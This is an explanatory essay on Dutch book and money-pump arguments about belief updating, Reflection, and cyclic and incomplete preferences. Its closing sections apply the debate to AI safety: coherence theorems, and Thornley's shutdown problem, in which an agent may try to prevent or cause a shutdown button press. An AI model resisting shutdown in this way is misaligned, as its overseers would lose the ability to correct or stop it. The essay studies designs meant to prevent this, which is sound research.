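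The philosophers Hild and Schoenfield reply that she should conditionalize on having learned "green", and not just on the object's being green. If a green sphere would lead to either message equally often, her probability that the object is a green sphere then stays at 1/3 and the exploiter makes no money. Gallow objects that an agent entitled to do this has learned more than that the object is green, so the reply changes the case.

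His own conclusion concerns Dutch book arguments in general. Suppose a second agent has the same probabilities but knows that she will learn either "green" or "blue". Her possible evidence doesn't overlap, so to avoid a sure loss she must conditionalize when she learns "green", while the first agent, with the same probabilities and the same evidence, must not. Either the right response to evidence depends on what else one might have learned, or an agent can face a sure loss without being irrational. Lewis avoided this choice by holding that an ideally rational agent's possible evidence never overlaps, but that doesn't help agents whose possible evidence does overlap.

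Lewis also assumed that the agent never mistakes her evidence. Suppose she and the exploiter both misread the score and believe the Vikings won when they lost. She sells the Super Bowl bet for 50 cents, the Vikings never play in the Super Bowl, and she ends up 45 cents ahead. Michael Rescorla removes this assumption in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*. His exploiter makes the bet that it buys back conditional too, and offers to buy it whatever the two of them believe about the score. If the agent thinks the Vikings lost, she will sell at any price, because she is certain that the bet will be called off. She then loses 5 cents whether or not they have read the score correctly.

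### Reflection

An agent can also bet on what she herself will think. In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a principle for such cases, which he called Reflection:

P(H | my later probability for H will be r) = r.

Someone who supposes that tomorrow she will think rain 70% likely should, on that supposition, think it 70% likely now. If she doesn't, she expects her later opinion to be wrong in a particular direction. Van Fraassen showed how an exploiter can use this against her.

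Rabinowicz works through an example from Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991). An agent thinks there is a 1/5 chance that her probability for a statement will later be 1/2 or less, and that the statement is 3/4 likely to be true if that happens. The exploiter sells her two bets. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if her probability does turn out that low. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the statement is true, but is called off if her probability stays above 1/2. If her probability is 1/2 or less, she gains $4 on the first bet and sells the second back for $10, losing $5 on it, for a net loss of $1. Otherwise, the second bet is called off and she loses the $1 she paid for the first.

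Most philosophers nevertheless think Reflection is false, because people sometimes have good reason to distrust their later opinions. Christensen imagines a man who has just taken LSQ, a drug whose only effect is to convince him within an hour that he can fly. Reflection requires him to think now that, if he comes to believe he can fly, he probably can.

In Talbott's example, a woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten and will have forgotten the dinner in a year, so she expects to give it a probability of 0.1 then. Reflection would require her to give it 0.1 now, supposing that happens. If she sensibly gives it 0.99 instead, she will pay 99 cents today for a $1 bet that she ate spaghetti and sell it for 10 cents in a year. She loses 89 cents, although her opinion is reasonable on both dates.

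These cases also cast doubt on Lewis's argument, because it too infers irrationality from a sure loss on bets made at different times. Christopher Hitchcock tried to separate the two arguments by asking what the exploiter knows. A year later, the woman must have forgotten her first bet as well as her dinner, since otherwise she could work out from the bet what she used to believe. The exploiter remembers the bet and so knows more than she does. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't cover LSQ, which leaves the man's memory intact. Rachael Briggs distinguishes inconsistency, which she finds in violations of conditionalization, from the self-doubt of someone who violates Reflection. The distinction fits the examples, though it is hard to say exactly what the inconsistency is.

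In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla argues that van Fraassen's scheme does not produce a sure loss. The exploiter has to make its last offer exactly when the agent's probability has reached the stated value, and nobody has infallible access to another person's beliefs. If the exploiter misses the moment, the agent keeps her first bets and may win them. Rescorla also proves that a coherent agent who conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss even if she violates Reflection, as long as she becomes certain of one of a list of exclusive possibilities, whether or not it is true.

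This shows that doubting one's later opinions doesn't by itself make an agent lose money. The result offers little protection to the man on LSQ, who will change his mind without any evidence and so won't conditionalize. It also offers little protection to an agent that posts its prices in public, because an exploiter can then make the bets depend on the posted price instead of the belief behind it.

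### Two people with one purse

Christensen concluded more broadly that Dutch books over time are no test of rationality. In any such book, replacing the agent's later self with a second person who has the same opinions produces a double-agent Dutch book.

Suppose a husband gives a dry weekend a probability of 0.6, and his wife, whom he considers a pessimist, gives it 0.5. The exploiter sells him a bet that pays $1 if the weekend is dry for 60 cents, and buys the same bet from her for 50 cents. Whatever the weather, the exploiter gains 10 cents from the couple's joint account. Apart from the side bet, the exploiter makes the same trades in the football example when the Vikings get through.

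Christensen argues that the couple's disagreement doesn't make either of them irrational. If a sure loss doesn't show that two people who disagree are irrational, then a sure loss with the same structure doesn't show that one person is irrational for disagreeing with her later self. Miller (2022) points out in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that Christensen accepts conditionalization but, by reasoning this way, gives up the leading argument for it.

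The comparison suits Reflection better than it suits Lewis's case. The man on LSQ knows what he will believe without endorsing it, much as the husband knows his wife's opinion without sharing it. The football agent, by contrast, has two conflicting attitudes at the same time, since she values the Super Bowl bet at 60 cents conditional on the Vikings getting through and already intends to value it at 50 cents if they do.

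Whether the couple's disagreement is irrational depends on its source. If the wife has seen a forecast that her husband hasn't, both may be judging their evidence well. Philosophers disagree about whether both can be rational if they have shared all their evidence and still differ. Christensen allowed that reasonable people might start from different probabilities, but he later treated disagreement with an equally competent person as a reason for concern. In one of his examples, two people add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals. At least one has made a mistake, and they may not be able to tell who.

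Miller compares such cases to a computer system with a faulty component and no trusted part that can correct it. Neither of two people can outvote the other, and splitting the difference would give the right total only if both had made errors that exactly cancelled out. He thinks such uncorrected faults lie behind Dutch strategies and disagreements as well as ordinary Dutch books, so he sees no principled reason to count only ordinary Dutch books against an agent's ideal rationality. Blaming a fault is plausible for the restaurant bill but less so for the couple with different forecasts, since it's possible that neither made a mistake.

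The couple are certain to lose money only if they share an account and the exploiter trades with both of them at their own prices. The husband's bet gains 40 cents on a dry weekend and loses 60 on a wet one, while his wife's loses 50 cents on a dry weekend and gains 50 on a wet one. A joint account therefore loses 10 cents whatever the weather. With separate accounts, each has made a bet that he or she considers fair, and neither is certain to lose. If the exploiter trades with only one of them, the joint account holds an ordinary bet. If both leave a margin of 5 cents, he buys at 55 cents and she sells at 55, so the exploiter makes nothing.

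The couple only need to follow the law of one price to be safe from a Dutch book, even if they disagree about the weather. The law requires the same bet to have the same price, no matter who asks or how the question is phrased. They could both quote 55 cents, or let one of them do all the betting. A principal whose many copies of one AI agent quote different prices can use the same remedies.

A person always shares her money with her later self, so the woman who ate spaghetti can't protect herself with separate accounts. But she can write down what she ate, and if she trusts the note in a year, her price for the bet will still be close to 99 cents. A note won't help the man on LSQ, because whatever he writes down, the drug will convince him that he can fly. He would do better to have someone else hold his money until the drug wears off.

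## Money pumps against cyclic preferences

Cyclic preferences can have ordinary causes. Gustafsson describes someone choosing between one, two and three lumps of sugar in her coffee. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one.

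Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never makes a visible difference to the grass, so it always seems worth the time saved. But many crossings ruin the lawn, which is worse than no crossings at all, so the preferences form a cycle. Someone who compares three flats in pairs on rent, size and location, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three, can also have cyclic preferences.

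### The standard pump

The coffee drinker has a cup with one lump of sugar. A trader makes her up to three offers, making each later offer only if she accepted the previous one.

| Offer | She gives up | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One lump (A) | Three lumps (C) |
| 2 | Three lumps (C) | Two lumps (B) |
| 3 | Two lumps (B) and one cent | One lump (A) |

She prefers what she gets each time, so she accepts all three offers. She ends up with the cup she started with and one cent less (A−), when she could have kept A by refusing the first offer. A− is a dominated outcome because it is worse than A in one respect she cares about and better in none. The dean in the 1955 example charged for every trade, but one payment is enough to produce a dominated outcome.

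The pump assumes, among other things, that a small payment doesn't reverse her preferences, so that she prefers A− to B as well as A to B. Gustafsson considers an agent who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, and so has nothing small enough to pay with. In that case the trader can ask for a small chance of a larger payment, which will sometimes get him nothing but never exposes him to a loss.

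The pump also assumes that the trader keeps making offers, that her preferences stay the same while he does, and that she considers each trade as if it were the only one, which philosophers call myopic choice.

Making a plan is not enough to protect her. Suppose she considers every cup she could end up with and rules out only A−, because she prefers A to both A− and B, the only cup that A− beats. She aims for B and makes the first two trades. She can no longer get A, so her reason for ruling out A− no longer applies. Since she prefers A− to B, she trades again and pays.

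### Looking ahead

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees where the trades are leading can refuse to go on. Theorists usually model such a person as reasoning by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and using it to predict the result of each earlier choice.

At the third offer, the coffee drinker would pay the cent and end up with A−. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A−, which she likes less than the three lumps she would already have, so she would refuse it. Accepting the first offer would then leave her with three lumps, which she prefers to one. She therefore makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps her money.

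According to Rabinowicz, most philosophers came to think that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences, and he argued for this himself in 1995. Two years later he found a money pump that works on an agent who uses backward induction. It has three rounds, and if the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it in the next round.

In the last round she accepts whatever he offers, because she always prefers it to what she has.

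- **Second round, if she accepted the first offer.** She has three lumps, and he offers her two. If she accepts, she will end up with A−. If she refuses, he will repeat the offer and she will end up with B. She prefers A−, so she accepts.
- **Second round, if she refused the first offer.** She has one lump, and he offers her three. If she accepts, she will end up with B. If she refuses, she will end up with C. She prefers B, so she accepts.
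- **First round.** Accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she accepts.

She makes all three trades and ends up with her original cup, one cent poorer. Refusing an offer wouldn't help her, because she would accept every later one and so make two trades instead of three. That would leave her with B, which she likes less than A−.

### Trust after a mistake

To rule out refusing the first offer, she has to predict what she would do after refusing it, and to do that she has to assume that she would then choose rationally. But if backward induction is right, she could reach that point only by making a mistake, and someone who has just made one mistake may have reason to expect another.

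Gustafsson shows how this can stop the pump. Suppose the agent believes that if she accepted the first offer, she would later choose badly and end up with three lumps. She expects two lumps if she refuses, so she refuses and the trader makes no money. Her belief is consistent, though it may seem arbitrary. Given that belief, accepting the first offer would be irrational, so the bad choices she predicts would come only after an irrational one. Ruling out her belief requires assuming that people stay rational, and trust themselves to, even after acting irrationally.

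One way to avoid the problem is to use a sequence that ends as soon as the agent makes the move that backward induction prescribes. Rabinowicz (2001) described such a sequence in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*. The agent has A, and the trader offers B for it, then C for B, and finally A plus a cent for C. Any refusal ends the sequence. She prefers C to A plus a cent, so she would refuse the last offer. She prefers B to C, so she would refuse the second, and she prefers A to B, so she refuses the first. She keeps A, although accepting every offer would have given her A plus a cent.

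This agent misses a gain, but the trader takes nothing from her. Gustafsson argues that missing a sure gain doesn't show that anything is wrong with a person's preferences. Suppose someone offers a woman a dollar, then two dollars, then three, and so on without end. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she never stops, she must give it all back and pay a fee. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by accepting one more offer. So anyone who prefers more money to less will either miss a sure gain or pay the fee.

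### Paying the trader to go away

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) turns the missed gain into a loss by having the trader ask for the payment first. The agent starts with A, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping if the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts, she gets | If she refuses, she ends up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
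| 1 | A− | B | Accept |
| 2 | B | C | Accept |
| 3 | C | A | Accept |

The reasoning starts from the bottom row. At the third offer, she can swap one lump for three or keep one, and she prefers three. At the second, she can take two lumps now or refuse and end up with three, and she prefers two. At the first, she can pay a cent to keep her cup or refuse and end up with two lumps, and she prefers to pay.

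She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. Instead, she accepts an offer to give the trader a cent and get no coffee in return. She is in effect paying the trader to stop making offers, because she knows that otherwise she will swap her cup for one she likes less.

At every point in this pump, the move that backward induction prescribes ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such a problem BI-terminating. They therefore need only a weaker assumption, that an agent who has made no irrational choice so far stays rational and trusts herself to stay rational as long as she makes none. The proof is by contradiction:

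1. Suppose it were rational for her to refuse the first two offers. She would then still be rational at the third, and would take C.
2. At the second offer she would know this. She prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would not be rational after all.
3. So if it were rational to refuse the first offer, she would go on to accept the second and end up with B.
4. But she prefers A− to B, so it is not rational to refuse the first offer.

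The proof does not rely on what she would do after a mistake. It shows only that refusing is irrational, so paying might be irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that she may well expect to take B if she refuses, in which case it makes sense to pay a cent for something she likes better.

The pump also works on longer cycles. The trader first offers to let the agent keep what she has for a fee, then offers the other options one by one, from the one just below her original option in the cycle to the last.

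The loss can also be much larger than a cent. Suppose the agent will always pay one cent more for the option she prefers, whatever the two options cost. The trader starts by offering her one lump for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, he offers two lumps for $1,000,000.01, then three lumps for $1,000,000.00, then one lump for $999,999.99, and so on down to three lumps for a cent. She prefers each offer to the next, so by backward induction she should accept the first. The argument is valid, but its assumptions are much harder to believe here, because she has to care as much about sugar when nearly bankrupt as before and trust a prediction that runs through a hundred million offers.

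An agent might try to protect herself by self-regulation, a rule against taking any step that could lead to an outcome she would not have chosen from the full list of possible outcomes. She would not have chosen A−, so she would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof above also applies to her, because she prefers A− to B and will get B if she refuses.

Tom Dougherty proposed a pump that requires no predictions. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe it, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. She can trade a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B plus a small fee for one of A. She prefers what she holds after each trade to what she would hold without it, whether or not she makes the other two. If she makes all three, she ends up with the same units she started with and has paid the fee.

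However, this works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, and only if her desire for another unit doesn't depend on how many she already has. It probably wouldn't work with three cups of coffee. It also assumes that making one trade doesn't affect her decision about the next.

### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step, as in the pump where she pays the trader to go away. It is non-forcing if her preferences permit every step but don't require all of them.

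Non-forcing pumps can work on people whose preferences are intransitive without being fully cyclic. Suppose a second coffee drinker cares only about taste. He can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so he is indifferent between the options in each pair. But he prefers three lumps to one. Transitivity would require him to consider one lump at least as good as three.

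If he starts with three lumps, a trader can swap them for two, then swap the two for one, and then charge him a cent to have three again. But his preferences don't require him to accept either of the first two swaps. If he accepts the first and refuses the second, the trader has only exchanged one cup for another. Gustafsson thinks this makes non-forcing pumps an implausible way to exploit people.

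A trader can do better by using small costs to break the ties. Suppose the second coffee drinker would pay up to a dollar to have three lumps instead of one. Then:

- he prefers three lumps for 20 cents to one lump for free, because he likes the taste enough to pay for it;
- he prefers one lump for free to two lumps for 10 cents, because they taste the same to him and one is cheaper;
- he prefers two lumps for 10 cents to three lumps for 20 cents, for the same reason.

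His preferences over these combinations of sugar and price form a strict cycle, so the forcing pump applies. If he starts with the free one-lump cup, he will pay 5 cents to keep it, since he prefers one lump for 5 cents to two lumps for 10 cents.

This method assumes that any small cost breaks a tie. But someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston might remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. The assumption is also a special case of transitivity, so relying on it assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove. Gustafsson answers that remaining indifferent despite the dollar works like being unable to compare the two trips, and he has a different pump for agents who can't compare their options.

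He also has a method that doesn't break ties. Suppose the second coffee drinker can choose among three coupons, each giving him a cup that depends on the roll of a die.

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon X | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Coupon Y | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Coupon Z | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

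If the die shows 1 or 2, coupon X gives him a cup he prefers to the one from coupon Y. On any other roll, he is indifferent between the two cups. It seems he should prefer X to Y, since X is sometimes better and never worse. By the same reasoning he should prefer Y to Z and Z to X, so he has a strict cycle again.

Gustafsson holds that rationality requires preferring a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse. He notes that the usual counterexamples to transitivity, such as the trips to Austin and Boston, don't count against this principle. But if the die is fair, each coupon gives a one-third chance of each cup, so anyone who judges gambles only by the chances of their outcomes would be indifferent between all three. Someone defending the coffee drinker's preferences could therefore reject the principle.

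### Not minding the loss

An agent could keep its cyclic preferences and stop objecting to paying for nothing. It might do this in two ways, with different results.

One way for an agent to avoid the pump is to refuse ever to pay. Such an agent prefers A to B but would rather keep B than pay anything for A, so the trader never makes any money. The small-payment assumption rules this out, since an agent that would give up nothing to have A instead of B hardly seems to prefer A.

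The other is not to care about the money. An agent that is indifferent between A and A− has lost nothing by its own standard, and Gustafsson agrees that it isn't irrational to freely lose money one doesn't prefer to have. But the trader can ask for something else. If the coffee drinker doesn't mind losing a cent but dislikes waiting, he can make her wait a minute for her own cup. She is safe only if there is nothing she minds losing a little of. If she is spending someone else's money, her indifference doesn't protect the owner, who may mind the loss.

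### Describing the options more finely

Describing the options in more detail removes some apparent cycles. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly when he could go mountaineering but not when he could go to Rome, so it is two different options for him. His ranking then has no cycle, with staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

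The finer description changes what Maurice does. Suppose he has a ticket to Rome, and a trader offers first to let him pay to keep it, then to swap it for a mountaineering trip, and finally to swap it for a holiday at home. By the last offer, he would already have turned down the mountaineering trip, so staying at home would be cowardly and he would keep his ticket. Looking ahead, he sees that he can refuse all three offers and go to Rome without paying.

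Maurice still needs foresight. If he considers one trade at a time, he will swap Rome for staying at home, swap that for the mountains once the trader offers them, and then pay to get his Rome ticket back. He takes a sure loss even though his ranking is consistent, because he didn't foresee that a later offer would make staying at home cowardly.

The first coffee drinker might try the same defence, saying that she prefers A− to two lumps, but prefers two lumps to "A− when I could have kept A for free". She would then refuse to pay at the first offer. But if people can always distinguish options in this way, no choices could show that someone has cyclic preferences. Broome concluded that a rule against cycles would then be empty, since nobody could break it.

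Gustafsson therefore proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can rationally care about being a coward, so his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. But if he also preferred the mountains to staying at home without cowardice, his preferences would really be cyclic and the money pump would work on him.

It is hard to say whether caring about having been pumped is rational. Gustafsson thinks it is not, because by the time one could regret a missed chance to keep A, that chance is a sunk cost. This is persuasive for the last offer in the standard pump, when A is already gone, but less so for the first offer in the later pump, when the coffee drinker still has her original cup. He replies that she already knows she won't keep it for free, so she should treat it as lost. This assumes she cannot decide now to refuse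 every offer and then stick to that decision, which defenders of resolute choice would dispute.

### Whether exploitable means irrational

One argument against cyclic preferences, which involves no trades, is that someone with a cycle would always rather have another option than the one she chose. Levy objects that preferences between pairs of options don't settle what someone prefers when all three are available. For example, Maurice would have no trouble choosing Rome from the full list. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if a rational choice from all the options is still possible, and vicious if it isn't.

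A money pump works even on an agent with a benign cycle, because she only ever chooses between two options at a time. But Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable makes her irrational. He compares her to someone who violates Reflection, as the man on LSQ does with good reason. His 2020 paper with Gustafsson leaves the question open.

In his own book, Gustafsson answers it with a further premise: if some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, then it is irrational to have them in every situation. Otherwise, he argues, whether someone was rational would depend on which situations she happened to face. If he is right, the coffee drinker's preferences are irrational even if she never meets the trader. But the premise doesn't imply that she is likely to meet him, and Gustafsson says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are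 likely to have bad effects.

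## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

A traveller has a free ticket to Austin and could swap it for one to Boston. She doesn't prefer either trip. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the Austin ticket would make her prefer Austin. But many people in her position would still have no preference with the extra dollar. They have a preferential gap between the two trips, which means they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them.

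Gustafsson points out that without the test of a small improvement, the distinction between gaps and indifference would make no practical difference. Replacing all of an orderly agent's indifference with gaps, and changing nothing else, would not make it easier to exploit. He therefore counts a pair of options as a gap only if some small gain or loss fails to settle the choice. He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical. If making the Austin trip a dollar worse doesn't make the traveller prefer Boston, then the Boston trip could also be made worse by some small sum without making her prefer Austin.

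A large change to an option can still produce a preference. In an example from Robert Aumann, someone prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. In between, there may be a range of probabilities in which the person can't decide, rather than an exact probability at which the preference flips.

No utility function can represent a gap. Austin with an extra dollar must have a higher utility than Austin without it, but if having no preference meant having equal utilities, Boston would need the same utility as both, which is impossible. Expected utility theory rules out such preferences with its completeness axiom. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory so that it can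 advise people who have them.

### A swap and a swap back

In 1997, Ruth Chang described the simplest pump against a preferential gap. The traveller starts with the Austin ticket and knows in advance that a trader will make two offers.

| Offer | She gives up | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin | Boston |
| 2 | Boston | Austin, minus a dollar |

A traveler has a ticket to Austin. She doesn't prefer it to a ticket to Boston, so her preferences allow her to swap. She also doesn't prefer the Boston ticket to the Austin ticket minus a dollar, so her preferences allow her to pay a dollar to swap back. If she makes both trades, she ends up with her original ticket and one dollar less.

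Her preferences don't require her to make either trade, so the pump is non-forcing and she may stop at Boston. A traveller who was indifferent between the two destinations would always stop there, because the missing dollar would make her prefer Boston.

### Why permission might be enough

Gustafsson nevertheless thinks the two swaps together are irrational, because the traveller knowingly pays for something she could have had for free. He argues that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, provided the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. People can act only at particular moments, so if every choice was acceptable when she made it, a rule against the whole series could never have stopped her.

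He then argues that the mistake must be giving up Austin in the first place. It can't be the swap back, because the free Austin ticket has gone by then and is a sunk cost. Giving up Austin was irrational even if she goes on to keep the Boston ticket, because whether it was a mistake can't depend on what she does later. She should have kept the Austin ticket as a precaution, since the swap could leave her with something worse than Austin but not with anything she prefers to it.

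In Rabinowicz's counterexample, the traveller is torn between two complete rankings, one with Boston at the top and one with Boston at the bottom. Trading Austin for Boston fits the first ranking, and trading Boston for Austin minus a dollar fits the second. But both rankings put Austin above Austin minus a dollar, so the two trades together fit neither. Gustafsson replies that the example depends on her considering one trade at a time, and that it still doesn't show when a rule against making both trades would have stopped her.

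A cautious traveller avoids Chang's money pump, but Gustafsson builds a forcing money pump that relies on her caution. The traveller again starts with the free Austin ticket, and the trader makes her up to four offers, stopping if she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts, she gets | If she refuses, she may end up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin, minus $1 | Austin minus $2, or Boston | Accept |
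| 2 | Austin, minus $2 | Boston | Either |
| 3 | Boston | Austin, or Boston minus $1 | Accept |
| 4 | Boston, minus $1 | Austin | Either |

The reasoning starts from the bottom row, where she has a preference gap and might choose either option. If she refuses the free Boston ticket, she therefore risks ending up with Boston minus a dollar and can't get anything she prefers to Boston, so she accepts the ticket. The second offer is then a choice between Austin minus $2 and Boston, and again she might choose either. If she refuses to pay $1 at the start, she risks paying $2 and can't get anything she prefers to what she gets by paying $1, so she pays the dollar to keep a ticket she already had. If small sums never close the gap, the trader can add earlier rounds with larger payments until she pays a large amount to avoid the whole sequence.

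Both arguments assume that an option stops mattering once the traveller has turned it down.

### Remembering refused options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley doubts that advanced AI systems would choose in this way. He describes a rule that lets an agent keep the gaps in its preferences. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option never chooses anything it likes less than that option. After giving up Austin for Boston, the traveller won't accept Austin minus a dollar, so she can't lose the dollar, but she can still end up in either city.

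The rule also defeats the four-offer pump. If she refuses to pay $1 for Austin, she can't later pay $2 for it, and if she refuses the free Boston ticket, she can't later pay $1 for one. So if she refuses the opening offer, she can only end up with Austin or Boston for free. Getting Austin for free is better than paying $1 for it, and getting Boston for free isn't worse, so caution now requires her to refuse.

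Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent foresees its options and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the traveller gives up Austin for a choice between two other trips, X and Y, and the rule excludes X because she likes it less than Austin. Choosing Y would go against her preferences only if she preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, she would also like Y less than Austin, and with foresight she would not have given up Austin for a choice between two worse trips.

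Gustafsson would object that the rule tells her to care about a sunk cost. That objection matters for his question, which is what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety have instead used money pumps to predict that sufficiently capable systems will maximise expected utility. To assess that prediction, we only need to ask whether such a system could follow the rule and would have a reason to. Thornley thinks it would, because the rule protects its preferential gaps from money pumps without making it worse off by its own preferences.

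He also denies that any "coherence theorem" proves the prediction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences expected utility theory can represent, not about losses. The Dutch book theorems concern beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete preferences. That leaves money pumps, whose premises are open to dispute. If the money pump for completeness failed, this would also weaken Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all rely on completeness, but not his pump against strict cycles, which doesn't.

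To follow Thornley's rule, an agent must remember the options it refused. The traveller may make the second swap if she forgets that she could have kept Austin for free, and so may a colleague who takes over the Boston ticket without knowing this. But she only needs to remember the best option she refused, or several if she can't rank them, because anything worse than a refused option is also worse than any option she prefers to that one.

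Surprises are harder to deal with. Suppose she swaps her Austin ticket for a Boston one, the airline cancels the Boston flight, and she must choose between Austin minus a dollar and staying at home. She likes both less than the ticket she gave up, so the rule forbids both.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops the idea into theorems. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent rules out any available plan that it likes less than another. If several plans remain, it picks one that was not worse than any other at an earlier stage. This second condition only breaks ties, so it never overrides a preference. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never chooses a plan when it could have had one it prefers, even if chance events occur between its choices. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes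 a strict preference. He also shows that without the tie-breaking condition, an agent with incomplete preferences can do worse than it needed to, even if it uses backward induction.

### A committee whose members hold vetoes

A group can have preferential gaps even if none of its members do. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine that they share a pizza and change the topping only if both want to. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

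| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Their committee therefore has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. A money pump can't exploit the committee, because the committee accepts only trades that make both members better off.

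Four years earlier, Wentworth had concluded that there was nothing wrong with incomplete preferences of this kind. He credits Nate Soares with persuading him that the committee can do better with a contract. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the committee will have mushroom and be able to switch to anchovy, and a 50% chance that it will have anchovy and be able to switch to pepperoni. If the members keep their vetoes, they will make neither switch. If both agree to give up their vetoes, John's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

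This contract doesn't benefit both members at all odds. If the chance to replace anchovy with pepperoni is three times as likely as the other, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25 when both give up their vetoes, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, the chance of anchovy stays at 75%, and the 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni. Both members' averages then rise by a quarter of a point.

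Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, by a contract between its parts or by binding itself in advance. They acknowledge weak points in their argument, which assumes that the parts expect the same offers and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

When the committee has a gap between two options, it refuses to trade either for the other, whereas Petersen's agent may accept such a trade. An agent might have both members' rankings and plan ahead under Petersen's rule. In the 50–50 case, it would never decide to refuse both switches, because both rankings put that plan below making both switches. It would therefore avoid the committee's loss without a contract. Petersen and Wentworth disagree mainly about whether it would still have gaps afterwards.

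### Acting as if the gaps were closed

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. A traveller who swaps Austin for Boston and then refuses to swap back for a dollar acts as she would if she had preferred Boston all along.

Petersen replies that choosing an option doesn't amount to preferring it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to the water and might do so next time. Likewise, the traveller might choose Boston over Austin plus a dollar one week and plain Austin over Boston the next. No fixed, complete ranking allows both choices, since it would have to rank plain Austin at least as high as Boston, and Boston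 at least as high as Austin plus a dollar.

His reply is weaker when an agent meets options it never considered. Suppose the traveller thinks the swap to Boston is final, and the trader then unexpectedly offers her Austin minus a dollar. She has a preferential gap between that and Boston, but she must refuse or she will end up with less than she gave up. Petersen calls this narrowing of choice "trammelling" and proves that it happens only when new options appear. Even then, if the options fall into groups and the agent can compare options only within a group, it keeps a free choice among at least as many options as there are groups.

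The traveller's options don't fall into such groups. If an extra $1,000 would make her choose Austin, she can compare Austin plus $1,000 with both Austin and Boston, although she can't compare Austin with Boston. Petersen's limit therefore applies to gaps that no improvement could close, not to most of the gaps people have.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats preferences as dispositions to choose, because he wants to predict what AI systems will do. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for this purpose, but says so only in a note, without a long defence. He asks whether a system would behave as if it maximised expected utility, while Thornley asks whether it would really decide that way. The difference matters less if an observer sees only one run of trades, since some complete ranking will fit what the traveller did. Over many runs, her changing choices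 between Austin and Boston would reveal that she has no such ranking.

### Designs for AI systems that don't resist shutdown

Some researchers want to give AI agents preferential gaps on purpose. In Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, the aim is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's about when this fails. Under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

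Making the agent indifferent about when it shuts down is a fragile solution, because an agent that is indifferent between shutting down now and continuing to work to collect ten coins will prefer to continue if it can collect eleven. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two options, the extra coin does not create a preference. Thornley therefore proposes agents with preferential gaps between outcomes in which they shut down at different times.

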